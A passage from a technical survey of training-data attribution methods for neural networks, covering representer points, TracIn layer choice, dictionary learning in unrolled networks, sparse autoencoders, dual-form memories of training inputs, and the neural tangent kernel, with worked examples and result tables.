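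The evidence that the new lists are better explanations is mostly anecdotal. For a positive review that began "This movie is good", all three top training reviews began with "This". Sui and colleagues suggest that the model may have linked the word to positive reviews. For another positive review, which began "I can think of no movie", the top training review began "I can tell you just how bad this movie is", although its label was positive. Many reviews begin with "This" or "I", so finding out whether the model relies on the first word would take a further experiment, such as changing that word.

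### What the last layer leaves out

Both methods treat the features as given and describe how the last layer combines them, but the training examples also shaped the features. For instance, photographs of tigers might help a network learn to detect stripes, which it then uses to recognise zebras. A decomposition of the last layer omits this contribution and treats the photographs as inhibitory examples for "zebra", because they are labelled as a different animal.

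*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022), co-written by two of the four researchers who introduced representer points, raises a related objection. It argues that the last layer of a text classifier is a poor place to measure similarity between examples. In a small network that sorted news articles by topic, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of different examples was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. When many examples affect the same weights, their individual effects can be large but cancel out, which makes it hard to tell important examples from unimportant ones.

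The 2022 paper proposes using the word-embedding table, the first layer of the network. Its method is a version of TracIn, which scores a training example by the inner product of its gradient and the test example's. For a single linear layer, this is the similarity of the two inputs multiplied by the similarity of their error signals. Embedding inputs are one-hot vectors, so only words that occur in both texts contribute to the score. The error signals pass back through all the later layers, so they also reflect how the network uses each word in context. For example, the gradients for "not" were similar in two sentences where it negated a verb, but not when one sentence used it in "not only".

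To compare the methods, the researchers took the 10 to 100 texts that each method ranked as most supportive of a prediction, removed them from the 50,000 training texts, and retrained the model. The table gives the average change in the prediction for the correct class, so a larger drop is better.

| Task and model | Representer points | TracIn, last layer | TracIn, word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
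| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.008 | −0.013 | −0.100 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.016 | −0.021 | −0.166 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.030 |

The two TracIn columns use the same method on different layers, so the choice of layer accounts for most of the difference. The advantage was smaller when the researchers considered only training texts that shared very few words with the test text: the change was −0.018, compared with −0.008 for representer points. They caution that their analysis of the last layer may not apply when only that layer has been fine-tuned, or when a model generates text instead of choosing a class.

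Later work also finds that the last layer is often weak, but questions whether cancellation is the reason. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added wrong labels to standard language tasks and tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores and retrained the model. The amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with the retrained model's accuracy. In the larger models, the best scores usually came from early and middle attention layers, not from the embeddings. With Mistral 7B, the best layers gave accuracies 10% to 15% higher than the worst layer, which was usually the last.

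Vitel and Chhabra got much better results from the last layer when, instead of averaging scores across test examples, they let each test example vote for the training examples that scored lowest for it. On Mistral 7B, this moved TracIn on the last layer from 12th place to a tie for first. The last layer can therefore be useful for cleaning a data set. Voting does not help explain a single prediction, however, because with one test example and one layer it leaves the ranking unchanged.

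## Dictionary atoms as combinations of training images in unrolled networks

Last-layer explanations don't cover the weights in earlier layers. Some networks use the same weight matrix in every layer, so explaining that matrix explains all their learned weights. In *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning*, Tolooshams and Ba (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, each column of such a matrix is a weighted sum of training images.

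### From sparse coding to an unrolled network

Dictionary learning approximates each image x as a weighted sum of a few reusable parts, called atoms. The atoms are the columns of the dictionary, a matrix D. Their weights form the code, a vector z that is mostly zeros, so that x ≈ Dz. For handwritten digits, an atom might look like a pen stroke.

Sparse coding is the task of finding the code for a given dictionary. The usual method minimises

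½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. A larger λ gives more zeros. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves this problem by starting from z = 0 and repeating the step

z ← S(z + αDᵀ(x − Dz))

The vector x − Dz is the part of the image that the current code does not reconstruct. Multiplying it by Dᵀ gives its inner product with each atom, and the step size α controls how much the code changes. The function S then moves every entry towards zero by αλ, stopping at zero. If αλ = 0.2, for example, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and an entry of −0.1 becomes 0.

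Each step of ISTA is a linear operation followed by a simple nonlinear one, like a layer of a neural network. Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in *Algorithm Unrolling*, trace the use of this resemblance to Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun, who in 2010 stacked ISTA steps as layers and trained the resulting network by backpropagation. The network reached the same performance as an accelerated version of ISTA about 20 times faster.

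Gregor and LeCun learn the matrices in the layers directly. Tolooshams and Ba instead keep the dictionary D in every layer and adjust it during training. Their encoder runs T steps of ISTA, and their decoder multiplies the final code by D to rebuild the image.

### The dictionary theorem

Let the columns of X be the n training images and the columns of Z their codes. The theorem concerns the objective

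½‖X − DZ‖² + λ‖Z‖₁ + (ω/2)‖D‖²

where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The last term is weight decay on the dictionary. At a stationary point, with the codes held fixed, the derivative with respect to D is zero:

−(X − DZ)Zᵀ + ωD = 0

Collecting the terms in D gives D(ZZᵀ + ωI) = XZᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and so

D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ + ωI)⁻¹

Since Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + ωI) = (ZᵀZ + ωI)Zᵀ, the inverse can move to the other side of Zᵀ. This gives the form in which Tolooshams and Ba state the theorem:

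D = XG⁻¹Zᵀ, where G = ZᵀZ + ωI

Each atom is therefore X multiplied by a list of n numbers, which is a weighted sum of training images.

Suppose there is one atom and two images, with codes 2 and 1, and ω = 1. Then ZZᵀ + ω = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the atom is

(2x₁ + x₂)/6 = x₁/3 + x₂/6

The two forms of the theorem give the same atoms but require very different amounts of computation. G has one row per training image, while ZZᵀ + ωI has one row per atom. With 30,000 images and 500 atoms, G has 900 million entries and ZZᵀ + ωI has 250,000.

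The theorem differs slightly from the stopping-condition formula applied to another layer. The decoder's input is the code, so that formula makes the *rows* of D weighted sums of codes. The images are the decoder's targets, and they enter the *columns* of D because the error signal for squared error, Dz − x, contains the target x. With absolute error, the error signal would contain only signs, and the atoms would not have to be sums of images.

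Tolooshams and Ba point out that the theorem holds for dictionary learning with or without unrolling. The proof requires a linear decoder, squared error and the penalty, but it does not depend on how the codes were found.

### Two ways to split a reconstruction

Let ẑ be the code of a new image. Its reconstruction is Dẑ = XG⁻¹Zᵀẑ. Multiplying the last three factors first gives a list of weights β = G⁻¹Zᵀẑ, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of training images:

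Dẑ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_nx_n

Multiplying X by G⁻¹ first gives a sum weighted by code similarity. Writing v_k for column k of XG⁻¹ and z_k for the code of training image k,

Dẑ = v₁(z₁ · ẑ) + v₂(z₂ · ẑ) + … + v_n(z_n · ẑ)

In the example, a new image with code 3 has the reconstruction x₁ + x₂/2. The two sums divide it as follows.

| Training image | Weight β | Code similarity | Vector v that the similarity multiplies |
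|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, code 2 | 1 | 6 | (x₁ − x₂)/3 |
| x₂, code 1 | 0.5 | 3 | (5x₂ − 2x₁)/6 |

Tolooshams and Ba call v_k a transformed training image. More simply, it is the network's reconstruction error on training image k, divided by ω, because substituting the theorem into X − DZ gives ωXG⁻¹. In the example, the reconstruction error on x₁ is x₁ − 2(x₁/3 + x₂/6) = (x₁ − x₂)/3.

The similarity-weighted sum is therefore the representer-point decomposition of the decoder, and it has the same weakness. A training image that the network reconstructs perfectly adds nothing to the sum, even if its code is identical to the new image's. Tolooshams and Ba conclude that the images with the most similar codes contribute the most, but this follows only if the reconstruction errors are similar in size.

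Code similarity can also disagree with the weights β. The smaller form of the theorem gives β_k = z_k · (ZZᵀ + ωI)⁻¹ẑ, which discounts atoms that many images use. Suppose that no image uses both of two atoms, that the squared codes add up to 99 for the first atom and 4 for the second, that ω = 1, and that the new code is (3, 1). A training image with code (2, 0) then has similarity 6 and weight 6/100 = 0.06, while one with code (0, 2) has similarity 2 but weight 2/5 = 0.4, because it shares the rarer atom.

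### Demonstrations on handwritten digits

Tolooshams and Ba trained a network with 15 encoder layers and 500 atoms on the MNIST digits 0 to 4. They displayed several atoms beside the training images with the highest and lowest weights in each atom, and used the formula to estimate the atoms from part of the training data. They did the same for new digits, rebuilding each from the 200 training images that contributed most. Images with high weights looked like the new digit, unlike those with low weights.

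The codes also captured differences within a class. For one new image of a 1, the similarities were low for training 1s that tilted left and high for those that tilted right. For a new 2, the training 2s had the highest similarities of any class.

The network gave lower weights when the new image was a resized CIFAR photograph than when it was an MNIST digit. The largest weights were above 1 for digits, but often half or a tenth as large for photographs. Tolooshams and Ba interpret this as a sign that the network represents photographs badly. That is plausible, but a faint digit could also get low weights, because the weights are proportional to the code. The reconstruction error is a more direct check and requires no training images.

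This evidence is illustrative and consists mostly of selected pictures. Tolooshams and Ba did not test what happens when the highest-weighted images are removed and the network is retrained. Similar digits might take the place of the missing ones. In the one-atom example, removing x₁ while keeping x₂'s code at 1 changes the atom to x₂/2, so the weight on x₂ triples. Retraining would also change the code, but the theorem doesn't describe that change because it takes the codes as given.

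The theorem also assumes that training reached a stationary point. As with the stopping-condition formula, stopping slightly short of that point can cause a large error, but here the error depends on how much the network uses each atom. For an atom that never shares an image with another atom, the error is the atom's remaining gradient divided by ω plus the sum of its squared codes. Commonly used atoms are therefore close to what the formula gives even if training stops early, while rarely used ones may be far from it, especially when ω is as small as the 0.001 that Tolooshams and Ba used to construct G.

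### Backpropagation through the encoder

The derivation uses only the gradient through the decoder. In an unrolled network, D also appears in every encoder layer, so changing D changes the codes. Full backpropagation adds a term for this effect.

The extra term is easiest to see with one atom d and one encoder layer. Starting from zero, the layer computes the code z = α(d · x) − αλ, provided this is positive. Let r = x − zd be the reconstruction error. Ignoring weight decay, a step of gradient descent on ½‖r‖² with learning rate η adds

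ηzr + ηα(r · d)x

to the atom. The part containing zr comes from the decoder, and the multiple of x comes from the encoder.

Suppose the only training image is (1, 0), the atom starts at the random value (1, 1), α = 0.4 and λ = 0.5. Then z = 0.2 and r = (0.8, −0.2). With η = 1, the decoder adds (0.16, −0.04) and the encoder adds (0.24, 0). The encoder more than doubles the change within the span of the training image but does not affect the component outside it.

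The decoder, by contrast, reduces the off-span part from 1 to 0.96. Training would never change a classifier's first-layer weight on a coordinate that is zero in every training input, but a decoder has to output zero there, so training corrects any other output. For example, if a border pixel is black in every training digit, training pushes each atom the network uses towards black at that pixel.

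With more layers, the encoder's term includes multiples of the current atoms as well as of the training images. Under gradient descent, each atom is then a combination of training images and the random initial atoms. With a small learning rate, the decoder's gradient and weight decay can only shrink the off-span part of the dictionary, but the encoder's term can also enlarge it. When training with the full gradient stops at a stationary point, G⁻¹Zᵀ generally no longer gives the right coefficients, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the off-span part is zero.

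The size of this problem depends on the training loss. If the loss includes λ‖z‖₁, the encoder's term shrinks as the number of layers grows, because the code approaches the minimum of that loss, where small changes to the code have less and less effect on the loss. If the loss is the reconstruction error alone, the term remains, because λ keeps the code away from the minimum of that error.

Tolooshams and Ba recommend training on the reconstruction error alone. In their experiments, this recovered known dictionaries more accurately, and including λ‖z‖₁ in the loss made training on image denoising unstable. The theorem therefore does not exactly describe networks trained with their recommended loss. Adding layers would not remove the discrepancy, and *Understanding approximate and unrolled dictionary learning for pattern recovery* (2021) concludes that unrolling is mainly of interest with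 few layers.

### Sparse autoencoders and the convex hull

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary for a network's internal activations instead of for images. Researchers hope each atom will correspond to a recognisable concept, such as rabbit ears. The encoder usually has separate weights, so D appears only in the decoder and backpropagation adds no extra term to its gradient. With squared error and weight decay, the dictionary theorem then applies at any stationary point, once the decoder's bias has been subtracted from the activations.

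However, activations usually span their whole space, so every possible atom is a combination of them. Much of a trained atom's direction may also come from its random initialization. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues observed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that the loss levels off early, while atoms are still near their initial values. They therefore tested autoencoders with random components, including some whose atoms had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. At a similarity of 0.8, 64% of an atom's squared length lies along its starting direction.

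These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that the data determined the atoms.

Two training runs on the same data can produce different atoms, which would also change the list of examples behind each atom. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts this with classical dictionary learning, whose solutions are often unique up to the order and sign of the atoms. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) matched the atoms from repeated runs of a standard sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, an image model, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.54.

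Fel and colleagues propose a stricter constraint than requiring atoms to lie in the span. In an archetypal sparse autoencoder, each atom is a weighted average of activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. There are too many activations to give each one a weight, so the method averages 32,000 cluster centres found by k-means instead. A relaxed version lets atoms move a limited distance outside the hull.

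The constraint rules out some potentially useful atoms, such as x₁ − x₂, which captures what one activation has and another lacks but normally lies outside the hull. Even so, on DINOv2 the relaxed version explained 89.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.5% for the standard autoencoder. The similarity between runs rose to 0.93, and the average cosine similarity between an atom and its nearest real activation rose from 0.45 to 0.94.

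Fel and colleagues also prove a bound on how far two archetypal dictionaries can differ, but it is too loose to explain this stability. For k atoms and identical data, the bound is 2√k times the norm of the data matrix. Any two dictionaries whose atoms lie in the hull differ by at most 2√k times the length of the longest single activation, which is never greater than the norm of the matrix.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) offer another explanation in *Ablating Archetypes*. The archetypal dictionary starts as a copy of the cluster centres, which are the same in every run, so the runs begin with identical atoms. They initialised an ordinary sparse autoencoder the same way and compared the methods on DINOv2 and on Pythia-160m, a small language model. Lower distances mean the runs agree more closely.

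| Autoencoder and starting atoms | DINOv2: distance between runs | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: distance between runs | Pythia: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary autoencoder that started from cluster centres was the most stable on both models and reconstructed the activations better than the archetypal one. In a separate experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave each run its own random starting atoms. After 50 million tokens, the distance between runs had fallen to about 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders, but only to 0.35 for archetypal ones.

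The tests are strong evidence that most of the reported stability came from the shared starting point. They cover only one class of images and one layer of one language model, and they don't search over settings, so the constraint may still help elsewhere.

The hull constraint may still have other advantages. Fel and colleagues trained autoencoders on collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object got its own atom. On DINOv2, accuracy was 95% with the constraint and 81% for a standard autoencoder. They also measured how closely atoms matched the directions a classifier uses to recognise each class. With 32,000 atoms on ConvNeXt, another image model, the relaxed version scored up to 0.56 and the standard one 0.17. With 512 atoms, however, the same relaxed setting did worse than the standard autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder that starts from cluster centres would be a useful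 comparison here too.

For data attribution, the hull weights identify clusters of activations instead of single examples. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the constraint to build 32,000 atoms for DINOv2 from 128,000 cluster centres, and these atoms explained over 88% of the variance. The centres summarise activations from 1.4 million images, with 261 activations per image. If the clustering used every activation once, each centre would summarise about 2,900 activations on average, so even an atom that coincides with one centre could draw on thousands of image patches.

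## Recording every input a layer was trained on

Unlike representer points and the dictionary theorem, the sum over training steps does not need a stationary point, but computing it requires a record of the whole training run. Irie and colleagues kept such records for small networks and used them to find which training inputs resembled a new input in each layer.

### A linear layer as attention

Attention in language models is a lookup in a memory. It compares a query vector with a set of stored key vectors, and each comparison gives an attention weight. Each key is paired with a stored value vector, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its key's weight.

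A linear layer trained by plain gradient descent does the same thing. Let e_t = −η_tδ_t be the error signal at step t, scaled by the learning rate and reversed in sign. The layer's output on a new input x is then

Wx = W₀x + e₁(x₁ · x) + … + e_T(x_T · x)

Irie and colleagues treat the new input as the query, the training inputs as keys and the scaled error signals as values. They call this attention "unnormalised" because its weights are raw inner products. Standard attention passes these through a softmax so they sum to 1.

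In the two-example regression problem, training starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.5 and targets of 1 and 3. After two steps the memory has four slots, and the table gives their effect on the new input (1, 1, 5).

| Step | Key | Value | Attention weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | x₂ | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | x₁ | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | x₂ | −0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |

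The contributions add up to 2.5, the same output that the trained weights (1.25, 1.25, 0) give. The identity is exact, but it covers one layer at a time. In a deep network, the query for the second layer is the first layer's output after its nonlinear function is applied.

### In what sense nothing is forgotten

Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is forgotten in this form, because it keeps every input and every error. A review of memory models, *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025), repeats the point and describes linear layers as memorising the errors from training. *Nested Learning* (2025) likewise treats backpropagation in a linear layer as building a memory that links each example to its prediction error.

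This is true of the record but not of the weights. In the table, the two slots for x₁ cancel, so a memory holding only the two x₂ slots would produce the same weights, and nobody could tell from them that x₁ had been in the training set. If training uses weight decay, the contributions of old slots to the weights also shrink. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that the memory is not unique and that decomposing the trained matrix can give a more compact one. The advantage of their memory is that its keys are training inputs.

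### The size of the record

The digit classifier in the 2022 experiments has three linear layers, whose inputs contain up to 800 numbers. It trained for 3,000 steps on 128 images at a time, which makes 384,000 slots per layer. The keys therefore take up roughly

3 × 800 × 384,000 ≈ 922 million numbers

or 3.7 gigabytes at four bytes each. The network itself has about 1.3 million weights, so the keys need some 700 times as much space. The error signals would add another 618 million numbers. Some of this is avoidable. The first layer's keys are raw images that recur on every pass through the data, so a list of which image came when would do. The later layers' keys change as the network learns.

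Irie and colleagues estimate that recording every training input to a single attention layer of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take 14 petabytes, based on 300 billion training tokens and 12,000 numbers per token. They suggest avoiding this storage by training the model once, computing the queries of interest, then training again and comparing each training input with the queries as the layer processes it. This requires the training run to be exactly reproducible.

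### Digits and clothes

The classifier reached 97% accuracy on MNIST. For a test image of a 6, training images of 6s had high attention weights in every layer, but some 0s had weights as high or higher. The researchers therefore added up the attention weights for each class and checked how often the class with the largest total matched the network's output. The table gives averages over five training runs.

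| Layer | Matches the output when the network is right | Matches the output when it is wrong | Matches the true class when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Third | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

Irie and colleagues conclude that total attention correlates well with the output, especially in late layers. The first row is the right baseline for this claim because the query and keys in the first layer are raw images, so the totals don't depend on anything the network learned. Pixel overlap alone gives 75% agreement, and learned features raise it to 85%.

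The totals are also fairly coarse. In the later layers, where inputs are never negative, a class's total equals the inner product of the query with the sum of that class's stored inputs. It measures how close the query is to the average member of the class, weighted by the number of slots. A successful classifier would probably group its classes this way whether or not particular examples drove a particular prediction.

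The researchers also looked at when the 500 highest-scoring inputs for each class had occurred in training. They found no clear sign that recent ones mattered more.

A second network was trained on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and reached 97% accuracy on MNIST and 87% on Fashion-MNIST. The two data sets shared ten outputs, so one output stood for both the digit 9 and ankle boots. For a test image of a boot, the closest matches in the first layer were mostly other boots. In the last layer, the top three matches included handwritten digits, one of them a 9. This makes sense because nothing in training required the network to separate boots from 9s just before their shared output. For a sandal, however, the class with the largest total differed from the network's prediction, which was correct.

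A third network was trained on MNIST for 3,000 steps and then on Fashion-MNIST for another 3,000. It reached 85% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, but its MNIST accuracy fell from 97% to 45%, a loss known as catastrophic forgetting. It misclassified one clear image of a 1 as a 3, the label it had later learned for dresses. For that image, training examples of both 1s and dresses had high attention weights in the first layer, but by the last layer dresses had the largest total weight.

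In the dual form, ignoring every slot from the second 3,000 steps, in all layers, undoes the damage exactly. It restores the weights the network had halfway through training, and with them its 97% accuracy. This works because the first half of the record does not depend on the second. Ignoring the first half instead would not give a network trained only on clothes, since the errors recorded in the second half depend on what the network had already learned.

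### Matches in text

Irie and colleagues also trained small language models with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They trained one on WikiText-2, about two million words of Wikipedia. The query came from an article on an ironclad warship, at the word "principal" in a sentence about the ship's role. The three closest training positions were all in articles about warships, at the words "main", "secondary" and "primary", and each followed the word "Her". A sentence about Nina Simone's first hit song has a similar structure but was not among the top matches.

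A second model was trained on *Aesop's Fables* character by character. It matched a passage about a wolf running "as fast as his legs would carry him" with passages about a hare and a stork that also did something as fast as they could. These matches are intuitive and suggest that the recorded inputs capture context as well as the current character. But the researchers showed only a handful of cases, and they did not test whether removing the matching passages would change the model's predictions.

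### What the similarities leave out

All these results use the attention weights and leave out the values. They show which training inputs resemble the query, but not the direction or size of each input's effect on the output. In the four-slot example, x₁ has a total attention weight of 2 but a total contribution of zero.

Irie and colleagues tried multiplying each attention weight by the norm of its error signal, and saw no consistent trend. They suggest this is because a norm ignores signs. The example supports this explanation, since weighting by norms still gives x₁ the wrong total, 1 instead of 0, because its values of 0.5 and −0.5 no longer cancel.

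As with representer points, a training image in the last layer raises the score of its own class. The stored dresses therefore did push the misread 1 towards 3, but their attention weights do not show how much. Much of the push probably came from the first few hundred steps on clothes, when errors were large.

A hidden layer's error signal is a list of 800 numbers, one for each neuron, and its effect on the final score depends on the layers above. Plotting actual contributions to the output would require tracing each one through those layers.

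The researchers point out that the method cannot explain an already trained network unless someone recorded the training run or can repeat it exactly.

### In-context learning and translation

Other researchers have used the identity in reverse, to interpret attention as training. A language model can often learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning, and Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* as a hidden form of fine-tuning.

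If the softmax is removed from the attention formula, each token of the worked examples adds its value to the output, multiplied by the inner product of its key and the query. Adding the outer product of the value and key to a weight matrix applied to the query has the same effect. The prompt therefore acts like a set of gradient updates, with the values in place of the error signals.

Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples, using two models and six classification tasks. Of the test inputs that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also corrected 86% with the smaller model and 89% with the larger. Some overlap is expected, since the smaller model was right on about 75% of all inputs with examples in its prompt. The two procedures' changes to the attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2, compared with almost exactly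 zero for random changes. Accuracy also differed a lot. For example, on one set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 74% after fine-tuning and 93% with examples in its prompt.

*Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation is Meta-Optimizer on Output Projection Layer* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a translation system that looks up similar contexts in a store of past translations and raises the probability of the words that followed them. Without the softmax, the lookup amounts to a temporary update of the output layer. This update closely resembles fine-tuning but uses a different error signal. Fine-tuning uses the correct word minus the model's predicted probabilities, while the lookup uses the correct word alone, so a stored word counts in full even if the model would have predicted it anyway. In experiments on five German–English data sets, the system's predictions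 were closer to those of a fine-tuned output layer than to those of the original model or a fully fine-tuned one.

Both accounts depend on removing the softmax, which real models use. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, criticize this gap. They also argue that the resemblance to fine-tuning is largely formal, because it leaves open which loss and which training data the supposed gradient descent uses. The softmax matters because it divides every weight by the total. If there are only two keys and they match a query equally well, each gets a weight of 1/2. If a third equally good key is added, each gets 1/3. In the dual form of a linear layer, adding a slot never changes the contributions of the others.

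Ren and Liu use a kernel to make the account work for softmax attention. The exponential inside the softmax equals an inner product of features, φ(k) · φ(q), so one softmax attention layer gives the same output as a linear model on those features after a single gradient step. They also derive the loss, which is a negative sum of inner products between the model's outputs and the values. The equivalence is exact, but the learning it describes is unusual because the loss has no minimum and its error signals do not depend on how good the current predictions are. The loss's scale also includes the softmax's divisor, which varies by query.

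### Putting softmax into the memory

Irie and colleagues suggested that a network might work better if its memory of training inputs used a stronger form of attention, such as softmax. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026), which Irie co-wrote, shows that simply inserting the softmax breaks the learning rule. Each new slot's key changes the softmax's divisor by an amount that doesn't depend on the slot's value, so no step can be small, even when the value is.

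Their solution gives each slot an adjustable weight, which can start near zero. For kernels that equal an inner product of features, the original keys and values still implement gradient descent, so this change is unnecessary. After one pass through CIFAR-10, networks of both kinds were more accurate than every conventional fully connected network in the comparison. With longer training, networks trained with the best conventional optimisers matched or exceeded their accuracy.

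In these networks, the record of training inputs is the model, so it cannot be discarded after training. The record's growth remains the main obstacle. Schlegel and colleagues tested a version that adds a slot only when an input is far enough from all existing keys. This version kept most of the accuracy with a small fraction of the memory, but it keeps adjusting its stored keys and values, so a slot no longer corresponds to one training input and its error.

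### Compressing the record for larger models

Recent attribution tools keep the error signals as well as the inputs, and compress both. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) record both during ordinary training, since backpropagation already computes them. They then shorten each vector by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves inner products. When they trained the language model Pythia-410M on 1% of a large text collection, the final store took up 171 gigabytes.

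Wang and colleagues use the record to estimate what would have happened if one example had been missing from one training step. This requires following the effect of the removal through all the later steps, because their errors would have been different. In the four-slot example, the first slot contributes 0.5 to the prediction of 2.5, but removing it would have raised the prediction to 2.75, because the second step would have made a different correction.

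Their results also qualify the idea that nothing is forgotten. Apart from a brief period at the start of training, examples tended to have more influence on the final model the later they appeared. An early example lost the most influence when similar ones followed it. Its term stays in the sum, but the model would have learned much the same thing from the later examples.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides software that captures layer inputs and error signals from existing training programs without changes to their code. For a sequence of T tokens, storing the two sets of vectors takes T(N_i + N_o) numbers, where N_i and N_o are the layer's input and output widths, while storing the full gradient takes N_i × N_o. If both widths are 4,096, storing the vectors takes less space for any sequence under 2,048 tokens. The inner product of two examples' gradients, which TracIn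 uses, can be computed directly from the stored vectors as a sum over all pairs of tokens. Liu and colleagues ran several attribution methods this way on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four GPUs.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead computes gradients from the finished model, so it needs no record of the training run. It shrinks each layer's gradient with random matrices, then approximates the result with one or more outer products. This made attribution feasible for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, and the smallest version used 334 gibibytes of storage.

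They also compared several methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the outputs of models retrained on parts of the data, so a perfect score would be 1.

| Method | What it compares | Storage (GiB) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | Internal representations | 0.3 | 0.010 |
| GradDot | Gradients | 575 | 0.058 |
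| LoGRA | Gradients, corrected for curvature | 575 | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, one outer product | Gradients, corrected for curvature | 17 | 0.207 |
| LoRIF, 32 outer products | Gradients, corrected for curvature | 511 | 0.343 |
| EK-FAC | Gradients, corrected for curvature | 2 | 0.394 |

EK-FAC stores little because it recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries. This took 20 hours for 487 queries, compared with 26 seconds for the smaller LoRIF version.

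RepSim is the closest of these to the 2022 plots, although it uses representations from the finished model instead of recorded ones. Its score is barely distinguishable from zero. Adding the error signals by using gradients raises the score only to 0.058. Most of the improvement comes from correcting for curvature, which accounts for how other examples make up for a missing one.

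## Extending the result from one layer to the whole network

The terms recorded for a hidden layer do not add up to the network's output, because the layers above still transform them. We can cover every layer at once by replacing each input x with its tangent features φ(x), the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights. For a linear model w · x, this gradient is x itself.

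For a network with one output, the chain rule gives the loss gradient on one example as δφ(x), where δ is the error signal at the output and φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. A gradient step on that example therefore adds a multiple of φ(x) to the network's weights, just as it adds a multiple of x to the weights of a linear layer.

The layer inputs are still present in φ(x). For a linear layer with input h, the tangent features are the outer product shᵀ, where s is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. In a fully connected network without biases, the inner product of two inputs' tangent features is therefore the sum over layers of

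(s · s′)(h · h′)

Two inputs count as similar if they produce similar layer inputs and the network's output depends on those layers in a similar way for both.

### Networks that stay close to linear

If training moves the weights only slightly from their initial values w₀, the network is close to its linear approximation

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + φ₀(x) · (w − w₀)

where f₀ and φ₀ are the output and tangent features at the start. This model is linear in the weights and its features are fixed, so the earlier results carry over. The total weight change lies in the span of the training examples' tangent features, and the prediction is

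f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + c₁k(x₁, x) + … + c_nk(x_n, x), where k(xᵢ, x) = φ₀(xᵢ) · φ₀(x)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. At any finite width, both the kernel and the span change during training.

A network with two weights can show the effect. Let f(x) = w₁w₂x, with tangent features φ(x) = (w₂x, w₁x) and starting weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. Suppose we train it in very small steps on the single example x = 1 with target −2, using half the squared error as the loss. Each step changes w₁ in proportion to w₂ and w₂ in proportion to w₁, which keeps w₁² − w₂² at 3.

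| Stage of training | Weights | Output on x = 1 | Tangent features of x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) |
| Output reaches zero | (1.73, 0) | 0 | (0, 1.73) |
| End | (2, −1) | −2 | (−1, 2) |

The total weight change, (0, −2), is a sum of the example's features from every stage of training, not a multiple of its features at the start or at the end. The linear approximation would move the weights along (1, 2) to (1.2, −0.6) and predict an output of −2, but the real network outputs −0.72 with those weights. The approximation works much better for small changes. With a target of 1.9, the weights move by about (−0.020, −0.040), almost exactly along (1, 2).

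### Adding up similarity along the path

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, allows for the turning features by following them through training. With infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rate

dw/dt = −δ₁φ_t(x₁) − … − δ_nφ_t(x_n)

where φ_t gives the tangent features at time t, and the error signals also vary with time. The output on a new input x changes at the rate φ_t(x) · dw/dt. Writing k_t(xᵢ, x) for φ_t(xᵢ) · φ_t(x) and integrating over the whole run gives

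f(x) = f₀(x) − ∫δ₁k_t(x₁, x)dt − … − ∫δ_nk_t(x_n, x)dt

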